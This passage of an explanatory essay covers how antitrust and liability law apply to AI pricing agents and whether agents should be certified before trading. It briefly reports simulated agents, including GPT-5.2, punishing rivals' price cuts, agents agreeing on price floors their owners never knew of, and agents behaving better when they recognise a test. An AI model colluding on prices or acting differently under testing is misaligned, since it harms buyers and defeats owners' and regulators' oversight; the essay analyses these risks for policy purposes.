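The court decided only that these claims, if true, could amount to an illegal agreement. In 2025 another appeals court had rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels, whose software didn't pool their confidential data. So how a program handles private data seems to matter more than whether competitors use the same one. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, advised companies in September to "know what data go in, where the outputs go" and whether competitors' private information feeds into prices.

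California went further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. It applies to any pricing tool that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. A firm may not use such a tool as part of an illegal agreement, or coerce another firm into adopting the tool's recommended price. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two garden shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's listings might be using such a tool, but they would not be breaking the law without an agreement or coercion.

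EU law reaches similar results in a different way. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. It ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts the use of public data in pricing software but warns that pooling sensitive data in a shared tool can amount to collusion.

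### Who answers for an agent's acts

The same guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee who works under the firm's direction, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view outside competition law in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can also form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so the shop might have to pay for covers that nobody there meant to order.

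As of late 2026, it is fairly settled that a price-fixing agreement between people remains illegal when software carries it out, and that a firm generally can't treat its agent as a separate wrongdoer. The law is much less clear when two agents email each other and agree on a price floor that neither owner knew about. Comparing the agents to employees suggests that the firms are liable, but in a criminal case, US prosecutors would also have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. Laws against price-fixing mostly don't cover agents that reach high prices separately, without messages or pooled data, although buyers lose just as much.

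Compensation is harder still when many agents contribute to a loss. If a thousand buying agents each order slightly too much and together cause a shortage, a court may be unable to name any single decision as the cause.

### Should agents need a certificate before they trade?

A law could address these gaps by requiring an approved tester to pass an agent before it may set prices or place large orders. The EU's AI Act requires assessments only for listed high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary retail pricing. For some listed uses, such as scoring people's credit, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside tester.

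The main argument for certification is that owners have little reason to look for collusion, because they profit from it. An examiner could also use existing tests, for example by forcing a price cut in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did, and failing any agent that punished it. A certificate would also help a small shop that can't judge a vendor's claims.

The objections are that a certificate might not show how an agent will behave after the test. Changing one sentence of GPT-5.2's goal was enough to stop it from punishing price cuts, so the reverse edit could make a certified agent start punishing them. Every change of model, prompt or tool might need a new test. An agent can also pass when tested with one rival and collude with another, or behave better because it recognises the test. A certificate could then do harm by making owners and regulators less watchful.

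Monitoring during trade currently has better support than certification, because the penalties in the simulated market responded to what the firms did. Certification may still make sense for simple properties that don't depend on other agents, such as whether a spending limit holds or whether the agent stops when told to.

Another problem is that common standards could make agents more alike. If testing is expensive, most shops will buy one of a few certified agents, and vendors will train their agents to pass the same test. If this raised the correlation between a thousand buyers' orders from 0.01 to 0.1, total orders would swing about three times as widely, according to the formula for correlated demand. Shared tools carry a similar risk, since one faulty tool can mislead every agent that uses it.

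On the other hand, a marketplace can't trace an order through three companies if each uses a different system of identities and records. Reid and colleagues count incompatible standards among vendors as an obstacle. Both concerns can be partly met, because a standard can specify how agents identify themselves, sign orders and report their limits without specifying how they decide what to buy. Standards for behaviour are the harder case. If every certified agent had to stop buying when prices fell by 10%, the rule would itself cause the correlated reaction that regulators fear.
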